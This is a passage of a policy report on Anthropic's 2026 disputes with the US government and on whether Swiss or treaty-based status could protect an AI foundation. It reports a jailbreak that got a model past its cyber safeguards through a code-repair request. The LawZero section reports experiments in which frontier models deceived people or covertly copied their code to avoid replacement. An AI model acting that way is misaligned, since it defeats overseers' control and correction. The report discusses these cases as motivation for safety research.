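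The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, and did not think Congress meant it to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

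The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law and was not reviewing the orders on civilian agencies and contractors.

| Measure | What it did | Where it stood in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin had barred agencies from enforcing it |
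| Hegseth's order | Told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic | Lin had struck it down |
| Designation under section 3252 | Shut Anthropic out of national security systems | Lin had struck it down |
| Designation under the 2018 law | Shut Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain | In force |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling too.

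If the September ruling survives, it will cover far more than Anthropic. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors uncertain. Every developer retrains its models, and many attach conditions to their use. A foundation whose charter forbade weapons work would seem to fit the majority's definition easily, but it would lose only military customers that it had probably never wanted. Exclusion from public contracts puts little pressure on a laboratory that does not depend on them, but it would put strong pressure on a foundation that relied on the same government for grants.

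### Pressure through customers and suppliers

Hegseth's order to contractors was potentially much more damaging, because Anthropic's customers and suppliers had their own military business to protect. Anthropic replied at once that he had no legal power to impose it. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the formal letter was far narrower than the announcement and affected only work done directly under Pentagon contracts.

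Even so, more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner, whose contract was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration, although the agency has nothing to do with defence. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These figures were Anthropic's own, but the government did not rebut them.

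The order could also have cut off the company's computing power. Amazon and Google rent Anthropic the data centres it needs, and both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, Hegseth's announcement would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Neither had to, because Lin blocked the order within a month. A foundation in Geneva that rented its computers from the same companies would be open to the same threat, because a government can put this pressure on the supplier wherever the laboratory is.

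Anthropic came through the episode well. The government pointed out in court that the company's valuation had risen and that it was still speaking freely. Lin answered that her injunction had prevented the worst of the harm. Anthropic could also afford a long fight with its largest public-sector customer because most of its business was commercial, and it went ahead with its share sale in November. A small foundation with few funders might not have survived until the first hearing.

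### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, a version without the strict cyber and biological safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) noted that this included the company's own employees who were not US citizens. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

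Americans also lost access to both models, though some accounts left this unclear. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was removing them "for all users". Its other models stayed available.

The nationality rule had this effect because online services do not normally know their customers' nationality. A provider can see a payment card and an approximate location, but neither proves citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* reported that the company had no way to apply the rule at the time. Even if it could have checked hundreds of millions of customers, it would also have had to keep its foreign engineers away from the models.

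The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be about a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that the warning came from researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also said that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

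Anthropic was an interested party, and the government published neither the order nor its evidence, so outsiders could not judge how serious the flaw was. But the government's concern was reasonable given what Anthropic itself believed. The company had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous for general release, and Fable differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. As the Center for AI Safety argued, if people could easily bypass those safeguards, Fable would pose risks that would prompt officials to act against any other technology. Anthropic also conceded that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible and that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

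Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop an unsafe release. It wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence, rather than a private letter late on a Friday. The week before Fable's release, Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Within days, the administration went from that request to a compulsory suspension.

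Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the directive's likely legal basis. The act allows the Commerce Department to "inform" a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, usually naming particular buyers. Applying one to every foreigner in the world, for models that had not previously been under export control, was unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig likewise called it the first known use of export powers of this kind. Since the government had not explained why it chose Anthropic's models, some observers suspected a connection with the Pentagon dispute. The reported jailbreak is enough to explain the choice, though it does not rule out a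 connection with the dispute.

Access returned around 1 July, a little under three weeks after the order. The Commerce Department needed only one letter to get the company to switch off its best product the same day, whereas the Pentagon's measures required dozens of agencies and thousands of contractors to act, and most customers could ignore them. The order would also have been harder to challenge in court. Several of Anthropic's winning arguments before Lin relied on the ordinary statute for contesting agency action, and Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export law from that statute. Anthropic could still have made its constitutional arguments.

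### Invitations from Britain and Austria

Other governments saw an opportunity. Britain approached Anthropic in April 2026, while the Pentagon case was in the courts, and the company expanded in London. In June, Austria wrote to the European Commission about the idea of a European base.

A larger London office brings jobs and tax revenue to Britain, and gives Anthropic a second pool of researchers and a friendly government. But it would not have kept Fable running in June. Anthropic's London staff worked for an American company on American models, and the order restricted foreigners' access to the models both inside and outside the United States. A British researcher in London would have lost access to a model she might have helped build. As worded, the order also covered foreign staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that had helped test Fable's safeguards.

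Moving the headquarters to the European Union would have been a more serious step. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) argued that in Europe the fight "could not take this shape". That may well be right about a supply-chain label imposed after a dispute over contract terms, but it is less reassuring about state pressure in general. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and EU rules let a member state require an export licence for unlisted technology on public security grounds. Britain has its own export controls and can block takeovers of AI companies for security reasons. Either host would have powers much like the American ones, even if it had not yet used them against a developer.

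Whatever Anthropic made of the invitations, it kept its headquarters in San Francisco.

### How far US law would follow

A company that decided to leave would first have to move its models abroad. Under the US export regulations, sending controlled technology abroad is an export even when the sender and the recipient are the same company, so copying a model's weights from a data centre in Virginia to one in Vienna would count as an export. An export does not always need a licence, and before June 2026 no special control applied to most models. However, the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter, and a move on this scale would take months of visible preparation, during which such a letter could stop it.

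The regulations also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Permanent residents are normally exempt. The June order went further if it covered every employee who was not a US citizen, as Anthropic and Fortune described it. Such a rule is especially awkward for an international foundation, since employing people from many countries is part of its purpose. An American branch might have to keep most of its colleagues from seeing its work.

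US export regulations still apply to US-origin technology, including model weights, after it leaves the country, so passing it from Austria to a third country can require American permission. The same is true of a foreign product that contains more than a set share of controlled US content, usually 25 per cent by value, or that is made directly with certain US technology. It is unclear how to measure the American share of a model that a European laboratory has trained further from American weights.

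The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It also covered some weights that developers trained abroad on chips under US control. Its terms were more lenient for eighteen close partners, including Britain but not Switzerland or Austria. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but a later administration could revive it, and it still shows that the US government can claim authority over a model that no American built.

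A home government can also restrict what its citizens and residents do abroad. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred US citizens and permanent residents from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence. Within days ASML, a Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers there. A similar rule for AI would let the US government pull American researchers out of a foreign laboratory even if it had no power over the laboratory itself. Treasury rules already place similar restrictions on some American investment in Chinese AI companies.

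US law also makes it harder to move an existing company abroad. If a foreign foundation tried to buy control of Anthropic, the president could block the purchase on national security grounds. If Anthropic's shareholders swapped their shares for shares in a new European parent, the United States would generally tax that parent as an American company if they held at least 80 per cent of it.

### Starting abroad instead

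A body founded abroad would avoid most of these problems. It would have no American model weights to export, no American shareholders and no US headquarters for officials to contact. Hegseth could not use the Defense Production Act to make a laboratory in Zurich work for the Pentagon. The new body could also build on published research and openly released software, which mostly fall outside the export regulations. On these points the argument for a haven is sound, and it favours founding a new institution over rescuing an existing one.

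The disadvantage of a new foundation is that it starts without a frontier model or the staff who know how to build one. Britain and Austria were interested in Anthropic because it already had both. If the foundation hired experienced people from American laboratories, it would also take on their legal obligations, including their duty not to bring their former employers' secrets. It would probably still depend on American suppliers for chips and cloud services, and the US government could pressure them.

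The United States can also act openly against a foreign organisation, by putting it on a list of parties that need a licence to receive American technology or by imposing financial sanctions. In February 2025 it sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, a treaty organisation in The Hague. These measures are cruder than a private letter to a company in San Francisco, and they do more diplomatic damage when the target is in a friendly country. This gives a foundation in such a country some protection, but only as long as the US government wants to avoid that damage.

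A foundation in Geneva or Vienna would be harder for the US government to command, but if Washington punished it anyway, it could not bring the constitutional claims that protected Anthropic. Anthropic beat most of the February measures because it could invoke its rights to free speech and a fair hearing. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Lin suggested that Congress had left the usual hearing out of the older supply-chain law because it expected the targets to be foreigners without such rights.

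## What a host country can promise, and how such promises have held

A foundation that starts abroad depends on what its host promises and on whether the host keeps those promises. It can register under local law like any other charity, or negotiate a host-state agreement that gives it some of the privileges of an international organisation. States can also create it by treaty. Much of the evidence comes from Switzerland because it has long experience of all three arrangements and publishes the terms.

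### Registering as a Swiss foundation or association

Anyone with money for a public purpose can set up a Swiss foundation, and a supervisory authority checks that it keeps to that purpose. Unlike a foundation, an association has members, who can change its aims. Both are fairly quick to create and can apply for tax exemption if they serve the public interest.

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Host State Act* (2007) allows international non-governmental organisations to receive subsidies, and other federal laws make it easier for them to hire foreign staff. But the act excludes them from diplomatic-style privileges and immunities. A non-profit AI laboratory in Switzerland would legally be a local charity even if its staff came from many countries, and the police could search it like any other.

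### Obtaining a host-state agreement

The same act lets the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, offer much more to a few organisations. It can make their premises, archives and correspondence inviolable, meaning officials may not enter or search them. It can also give an organisation immunity from lawsuits, exempt it from taxes and customs duties, and free its foreign staff from immigration rules. The government decides case by case how much to grant.

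To qualify, an organisation must be non-profit and internationally useful, work in international relations, and be of special interest to Switzerland. A foundation that wants the status of an "international institution" also needs a structure like an intergovernmental organisation's and functions that governments normally perform. States must recognise it too, for example in a treaty or in a policy document that a group of them has adopted.

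An organisation with a private legal form can acquire this status, as the Global Fund and Gavi did. The Global Fund began in 2002 as a Swiss foundation so that it could work quickly. By the time it signed its agreement with Switzerland in December 2004, it supported 300 programmes in 130 countries. It explained that the nature and scale of this work had given it legal needs similar to those of an international organisation (Global Fund, 2004).

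Gavi followed with its own agreement in 2009, after separating from UNICEF, which had housed its secretariat. The Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Federal Council concludes a Host Country Agreement with the GAVI Alliance* (2009) justifies the decision on the grounds that Gavi's tasks were essentially of a "State" nature and that the public sector dominated both its representation and its funding. Gavi is still a foundation. According to Gavi's *Governance and legal structures* (2026), it also has charity status in the United States, which makes it much easier for American foundations to give it money.

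An AI foundation would want the same combination, but it would have trouble showing that its work is governmental. Buying vaccines for poor countries resembles what health ministries do, whereas companies train nearly all frontier models. The nearest precedent is GARDP, a Geneva foundation that develops treatments for drug-resistant infections, as pharmaceutical companies also do. The Swiss government's *Federal Council concludes privileges and immunities agreement with GARDP* announced the foundation's status in 2021, three years after it was set up. But GARDP had the advantage that the World Health Organization was one of its two founders.

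A sponsor of that kind also matters in the act's exceptional route. "Other international bodies" can qualify if they work closely with states, or with international organisations in Switzerland, on tasks that those states or organisations would normally do themselves. The Swiss Federal Council's *Host State Ordinance* bases the extent of their privileges partly on these connections. An AI foundation might therefore offer to test models for governments, or work with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, which is also in Geneva.

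Few organisations get a full headquarters agreement, the usual Swiss name for a host-state agreement. The Swiss Mission in Geneva's *The 46 organisations and secretariats in Switzerland* (2025) counts 28 that have one. The government still grants new ones. Lenz & Staehelin's *Switzerland grants international institution status to IFFEd under the Host State Act* describes an agreement that the Federal Council approved in December 2025 for a foundation that finances education. Other organisations have lighter agreements. The one published by the HD Centre (2022), a Geneva organisation that mediates in armed conflicts, includes tax exemptions and easier admission of foreign staff.

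These conditions are a problem for anyone who, like Bengio, wants a laboratory free of governments, because the Swiss government grants a laboratory immunity largely on evidence that other governments support it, fund it and sit on its board.

### Treaty status

Governments created CERN as an intergovernmental organisation, so it did not have to prove that it resembled one. Its agreement with Switzerland dates from 11 June 1955, according to the preamble of the UK Government's *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities*. A separate agreement with France followed when the site grew across the border in 1965.

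CERN's legal counsel, Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, explained in the CERN Bulletin's *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities* that without immunity, a state where CERN operates could refuse work permits to particular scientists or tax other members' contributions. But the host agreements protected CERN only in Switzerland and France. When CERN built the Large Hadron Collider, its main particle accelerator, more than twenty firms in about ten countries made parts for the magnets. Moving the parts across borders caused tax problems, and border officials sometimes held up CERN's staff.

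In December 2003 CERN's council therefore adopted a protocol extending the protections to other member states. The protocol needed twelve ratifications, which took several years. An AI laboratory with offices in one country and data centres in two others would face the same problem from the start.

### A worked example: police, a foreign court and a tax office

Suppose an AI foundation in Geneva keeps the weights of a powerful model on its own servers. Someone uses the model in a cyberattack, and Swiss police arrive with a warrant to copy the weights and usage logs. A New York court hearing a copyright case orders the foundation to hand over its training data. The Geneva tax office sends a bill for last year's surplus.

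If the foundation is an ordinary charity, the police can enter its premises and take copies of its material. The foundation can ask the police to seal the material until a judge decides whether they may read it, but this only delays a lawful search.

The New York order has no direct force in Switzerland. The American court would normally have to ask the Swiss authorities for help, and Swiss law makes it a crime for foreign officials to collect evidence there without permission. But the court can penalise the foundation through any assets it has in the United States, or order an American cloud company to hand over data the foundation stores with it. The tax bill depends on whether the canton accepts that the surplus serves an exempt public purpose, which is harder to show if the foundation competes with companies to sell its model.

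If the foundation had the same terms as the Global Fund's 2004 agreement, the police could not enter without the executive director's consent. All "data storage media" that the foundation owned or possessed would be protected wherever they were, including drives holding the weights. Swiss authorities could not requisition or confiscate its property, and Swiss courts could not hear most claims against it. The exceptions are narrow, such as road accidents and the enforcement of arbitration awards. The tax office would have to withdraw its bill. The foundation would also pay no value-added tax on official purchases, which would save a buyer of AI chips a large sum.

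The police could still get access to the weights, because the agreement lets the Swiss government take the precautions it considers necessary for the country's security. The government must first try to agree on the measures with the organisation, and either side can take a dispute to arbitration. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse et GAVI Alliance* (2009) contains nearly the same clause. The clause matters little for a vaccine fund, but a model that can break into computer networks is an obvious security matter. Arbitration would also come too late if officials had already copied the weights.

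Switzerland can end either agreement with two years' notice, and under the Host State Act it can revoke privileges that an organisation abuses. Two years is probably enough for an orderly move, though it would be barely enough for a laboratory that owned a large data centre.

None of this binds the court in New York. The Global Fund needed a separate agreement for protection in other countries. That agreement, the United Nations' *Accord sur les privilèges et immunités du Fonds mondial* (2009), dates from December 2009 but did not come into force until April 2019.

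If the foundation were instead a treaty organisation like CERN, the Swiss police and tax office would treat it much the same way, but courts in other member states would also have to respect its immunity once their governments had ratified the necessary protocol. A New York court would have to do so only if the United States had granted immunity too. Even then, people could sue the foundation there over its commercial activities, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that international organisations can be sued over these. Selling access to a model might well count as a commercial activity.

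Immunity also has a drawback that supporters of a haven seldom discuss. A rule that stops police from seizing weights also stops a safety regulator from inspecting them without consent. Someone harmed by the model could not normally sue in a Swiss court, although the Host State Act requires the government to make sure that immune organisations settle private disputes another way. A host that gave a frontier laboratory the Global Fund's terms without adding safety inspections would create something close to a regulatory haven, whatever it intended.

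### Three threats to a haven

A host-state agreement protects mainly against the host's own officials. A foreign power could also act against a laboratory through its suppliers, banks and staff, and the host could take sides in an international conflict. The table shows how each legal status addresses these threats on paper.

| Threat | Ordinary foundation or association | Host-state agreement | Treaty organisation |
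|---|---|---|---|
| The host changes its own law | Little protection beyond the courts | Strong, subject to the security clause and two years' notice | Strongest, because the host would be breaking with the other members |
| A foreign power acts through suppliers and banks | None | None | None, unless that power has agreed to hold back |
| The host takes sides | None; it must obey the host's sanctions | Partial | Partial; the host cannot decide alone, but the members can take sides together |

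No legal status that a host country can grant protects a laboratory's suppliers in another country. Three organisations have faced this limit, with very different outcomes.

### RISC-V

RISC-V is a free instruction set, the basic commands that software uses to control a chip. Researchers at Berkeley began it in 2010 with some Pentagon support, and a US non-profit later took it over. In 2019 the non-profit's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that members around the world would be "a lot more comfortable" if it were incorporated outside the United States. The non-profit moved from Delaware in March 2020 and became a Swiss association, RISC-V International, without any special immunities.

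Accounts differ on why RISC-V International moved to Switzerland. The organisation denies that any one country, company, government or event led to the move. It had earlier written that incorporating in Switzerland did not get round any existing restrictions but "alleviates uncertainty going forward". *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the organisation left to avoid potentially breaching US sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members. Both accounts can be true, since the members were worried about restrictions that did not exist yet.

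Pressure came later. In a letter published in November 2023, lawmakers warned that RISC-V let China develop advanced chips without an American licence (House China Select Committee, 2023). The Commerce Department disclosed in April 2024 that it was reviewing the security implications. In a letter published in September 2025, Virginia senator Mark Warner cited both the Swiss move itself and the Chinese companies that held nearly half the board seats as causes for concern (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). He urged officials to consider using "deemed export" rules against American companies that contribute to projects that blacklisted Chinese firms help to govern.

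The organisation has held up so far. Its membership grew from 236 in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025. *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research* (Shen, July 2026) reported an Alibaba executive's view that companies were still building a single standard together despite rising political barriers. Alibaba has an interest in that outcome, but the growth in membership is consistent with the executive's view.

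CSIS argues that the US government can no longer stop publication of the standard or choose who takes part, and that its only immediate option is to keep American companies out. That would reduce their influence over a standard that many of them use. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, likewise calls regulation "legally tenuous and potentially counterproductive".

Switzerland deserves only part of the credit. RISC-V's main asset is a public document, under licences that let any company use it regardless of jurisdiction, so Washington could withhold little even before the move. After the move, the organisation no longer had to follow American rules as a Delaware corporation when it dealt with Chinese members. This is an encouraging precedent for a foundation that publishes its models' weights, but a poor guide for one that keeps its weights secret and buys thousands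 of American chips.

### Libra

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency to be backed by a basket of national currencies. A non-profit association in Geneva, whose members included large payment companies, was to run it. In September the Libra Association (2019) said it would seek a Swiss payment licence. An executive told Swissinfo that Geneva would connect the project to the international financial system and keep it close to civil society groups.

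In October 2019 two Democratic US senators, Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, wrote to the heads of three Libra Association members, Visa, Mastercard and Stripe. They told the companies to proceed with caution until Facebook had answered questions about the risks (Office of Senator Schatz, *Schatz, Brown Warn Payments Providers Of Risks With Libra Association*). *US Senate pressure Stripe, Visa and Mastercard to leave Libra* (Bacina, 2019) quotes their warning of a "high level of scrutiny" covering all the companies' payment activities. The senators belonged to the minority party and had no power to give the companies orders. But all three soon left, as did eBay. PayPal had left the Friday before the senators announced their letters. Payments Dive reports that all five companies cited intense regulatory scrutiny.

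Swiss regulators did what they had promised. FINMA's *Libra Association* (2020) confirmed that the financial supervisor had started the licensing process, for a design considerably different from the original. The application was well advanced when the association, by then called Diem, withdrew it. FINMA's *Diem withdraws licence application in Switzerland* (2021) explained that the project would launch from the United States because it now used the dollar and targeted the American market.

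Diem moved closer to US regulators but still failed. When it sold its assets in January 2022, *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey* said that talks with federal officials had made it clear that "the project could not move ahead".

Officials in both Europe and the United States had serious reasons to oppose Libra. They feared money laundering, terrorist financing and loss of privacy, and a private currency for Facebook's users could have weakened central banks. An AI foundation with a better reputation than Facebook might meet less hostility. But Libra's members had far more money at stake in the United States than in Geneva, as do the chipmakers and cloud companies that an AI foundation would need. A letter from Washington could make those companies leave even if the Swiss authorities had approved everything.

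### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague has the strongest legal status of any organisation in these cases. More than 120 states belong to it, and an agreement with the Netherlands protects its premises, archives and staff. The United States, which is not a member, objected to the court's investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan and to its arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions against court officials, and by the end of the year his administration had imposed them on eleven judges and prosecutors.

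The sanctions froze any assets under US control and barred Americans from providing services to the people listed. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider, and that banks in Britain had blocked his accounts. Microsoft confirmed that it was in touch with the court while Khan was being disconnected from its services, but said it never stopped or suspended services to the court as a whole. It is unclear who decided to disconnect Khan, but he lost his email because of sanctions imposed by a country that had never joined the treaty that created the court.

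European companies complied as well. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told *Le Monde* in November 2025 that his accounts with American companies had been closed, that a travel site had cancelled his booking for a hotel in France, and that some European banks also refused to deal with him. The banks do this because they need access to dollars. The EU has a "blocking statute" that can forbid European companies from obeying particular American sanctions, but by the end of 2025 it had not used the statute for the court. The statute might not have helped much, since it did little to keep European companies in Iran after the United States restored sanctions in 2018.

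The Dutch government kept its promises, and no police officer entered the International Criminal Court's building. The court kept working and did not withdraw its warrants, although American staff risked penalties at home for helping the prosecutor. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German state-owned company.

An AI laboratory could not replace its chips as easily as a court can replace its office software, which takes months and during which the court can work on paper if it has to. There are few alternatives to American chip designs, and export limits may already restrict what a host can buy. The case suggests that treaty status helps an organisation survive sanctions, mainly because many governments have committed to it, but does not stop its suppliers from complying with the sanctions.

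### Proton and the Swiss surveillance ordinance

Proton, the company that took over the prosecutor's email, had trouble with its own host country, Switzerland. Scientists who met at CERN founded it in Geneva, and it sells encrypted email and other privacy services. A Swiss non-profit foundation has been its main shareholder since 2024. Proton has long advertised Swiss privacy law as a reason to trust it, so it resembles the proposed AI foundation more closely than most technology companies do.

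In January 2025 the Swiss government proposed a new surveillance ordinance. It would have required online services with more than 5,000 users to identify them, and the largest services to keep connection records for six months. Providers would also have had to remove encryption they had applied themselves, but not end-to-end encryption, which only users can unlock. The government could adopt these rules without a vote in parliament because they were an ordinance under an existing law.

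Officials argued that the rules would clarify the duties of different providers and help the police investigate crime. Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen, replied that the company would leave Switzerland if they took effect. In July 2025, while the rules were still undecided, Proton launched an AI assistant, Lumo. Citing the legal uncertainty, it put Lumo's servers elsewhere in Europe and planned to invest in Germany and Norway.

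Parties from left to right also opposed the draft in the public consultation. At the start of 2026 the government was reworking it, and the new duties were not in force. Swiss procedure partly worked, since opponents had a formal chance to object before the draft could become law. But an AI service left the country merely because the duties had been proposed.

A host-state agreement would have protected Proton's archives from the police, but Proton could not have obtained one because it is a commercial company and does nothing resembling a state's work. An AI foundation that sold its model to the public through an ordinary subsidiary would have the same weakness, since the subsidiary would have to follow whatever rules the host wrote for online services.

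The host may also change its law under foreign pressure. In 2009 the United States threatened to prosecute the Swiss bank UBS for helping Americans evade tax. Switzerland agreed to hand over details of about 4,450 accounts, despite its long tradition of bank secrecy. A Swiss court ruled against the handover in January 2010, so parliament approved the agreement that June to let it proceed. The United States had a strong case, because UBS had helped tax evaders, but Switzerland still changed its law within about a year once a large bank's survival depended on its American business.

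### CERN and Russia

In Russia's case, CERN's own members ended the cooperation. The council had already suspended Russia's observer status when it announced in June 2022 that it intended to let its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse. It confirmed the decision in December 2023. The agreement with Russia expired on 30 November 2024, and several hundred scientists at Russian institutions lost access to the laboratory.

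The break was partial. Russian scientists could stay if they worked for institutions outside Russia, and CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory near Moscow. Ukraine, an associate member of CERN, wanted that agreement to end too. Some physicists objected to the whole policy because CERN had kept scientists from both sides working together through the Cold War.

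CERN's immunities had no bearing on this, since they protect the organisation from individual governments and here its members acted together. People who want a laboratory to serve everyone will see that as a failure of the haven, while others will think an institution that cannot exclude an aggressor would be worse. An AI foundation would have to settle in its statutes whether it can exclude a country, because access to a frontier model could be of direct military use to that country in a way that particle physics is not.

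Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia on 28 February 2022, four days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. It considered this compatible with its neutrality, which in international law mainly means staying out of wars and giving neither side military support. Russia disagreed and stopped treating Switzerland as a neutral mediator. An ordinary AI foundation in Zurich would have had to obey the sanctions, like any other Swiss organisation.

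### Neutrality or credible institutions

The case for Switzerland usually starts from its neutrality, but some Swiss observers think its institutions matter more. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation, 2026) reports views collected for the AI summit that Geneva will host in 2027, from a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions. Neutrality was among the strengths contributors named most often, but some argued that the country's deeper asset is "structural credibility", earned through institutions such as the financial regulator FINMA, the national bank and the federal system of government.

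Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* also stresses trust in lean and effective institutions. Neither document is strong evidence by itself, because both come from people with an interest in promoting Geneva and neither tests the claim.

Swiss neutrality did not protect the customers of Crypto AG, a company in Zug that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. Customers trusted the company partly because it was Swiss. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it from 1970 and rigged many of the machines so that they could read the messages. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known of the arrangement since 1993.

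The institutions did better. FINMA continued with Libra's application after American politicians had turned against the project, and the consultation on surveillance gave Proton and others a real chance to change the draft. Parliament exposed the intelligence service's part in the Crypto affair, but decades late. The main counterexample is the UBS case, in which a court upheld bank secrecy and parliament then overrode the ruling under American pressure.

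If credible institutions matter most, Switzerland has more competitors than its supporters usually suggest. The Netherlands is a NATO member and close American ally with no claim to neutrality, yet it kept protecting the International Criminal Court after the United States imposed sanctions on the court's officials.

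## What non-profit and public developers have built so far

No non-profit or public developer has a frontier model, so none has tested these host-country protections with one, but several organisations have parts of the proposed design.

| Organisation | Legal form and base | Main funders | Announced resources | Output by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Non-profit, Montreal | Canada, Germany, donors, Nvidia | Up to C$300 million from governments, over US$35 million from donors | Research papers and a design |
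| Apertus | Project of two public universities, Switzerland | Swiss taxpayers | Time on a public supercomputer, a grant of about CHF 20 million | Open models with 8 and 70 billion weights |
| ICAIN | Research network convened in Switzerland | Swiss foreign ministry, universities, partners that donate computing | Mostly shared computing | Applied projects |
| Allen Institute for AI | Non-profit, Seattle | Paul Allen's fortune, US government, Nvidia | $152 million for one five-year project | Open models with up to 32 billion weights |
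| Current AI | Non-profit grant-maker, launched in Paris | France, charities, technology companies | Over $400 million in commitments | Grants, a chatbot, an offline device |

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025, two years after he proposed a network of non-profit safety laboratories. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he wanted an organisation that put safety ahead of commercial imperatives. He was reacting to experiments in which frontier models deceived people or tried to preserve themselves. In one, a model learned it was about to be replaced and covertly copied its code into the system where its successor would run.

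The second reason LawZero gives for being a non-profit is "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). But non-profit status doesn't protect it from governments, and it now depends on backing from Canada and Germany.

LawZero began with about US$30 million from donors. Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'* lists the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn among them. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, reported that the Gates Foundation joined in August 2025, when the total passed US$35 million. Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026, though LawZero (2026) did not disclose the amount. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the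 world from AI* put the staff at roughly 40 and reported that the executive director, Sam Ramadori, hoped to reach 100 within a year and eventually well over 300.

The government money is on a different scale. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). On 16 September they committed up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) to LawZero for a larger research team and high-capacity computing. Fortin (2026) reported in *ALL IN 2026* that part of the computing infrastructure would be in Canada, in partnership with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C. LawZero will also open an office in Berlin.

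This is a small version of the joint public funding that Bengio called for in 2023. Two governments are less likely than one to use a laboratory for national ends, because they would have to agree. But Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the investment as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms", which is hard to reconcile with a mission on behalf of all humanity. LawZero will also struggle to refuse either government's requests once it has hired hundreds of people with their money.

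### How Scientist AI is meant to work

LawZero plans to build Scientist AI, a system that would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. Most leading developers are instead building agents, which pursue goals by taking a series of actions. Bengio compares Scientist AI to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

The first step is to label the training data. If a web page states that a pill cures migraine, an ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences. LawZero's software would instead record that a particular author made the claim on a particular date, and leave open whether it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* treats only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results as facts.

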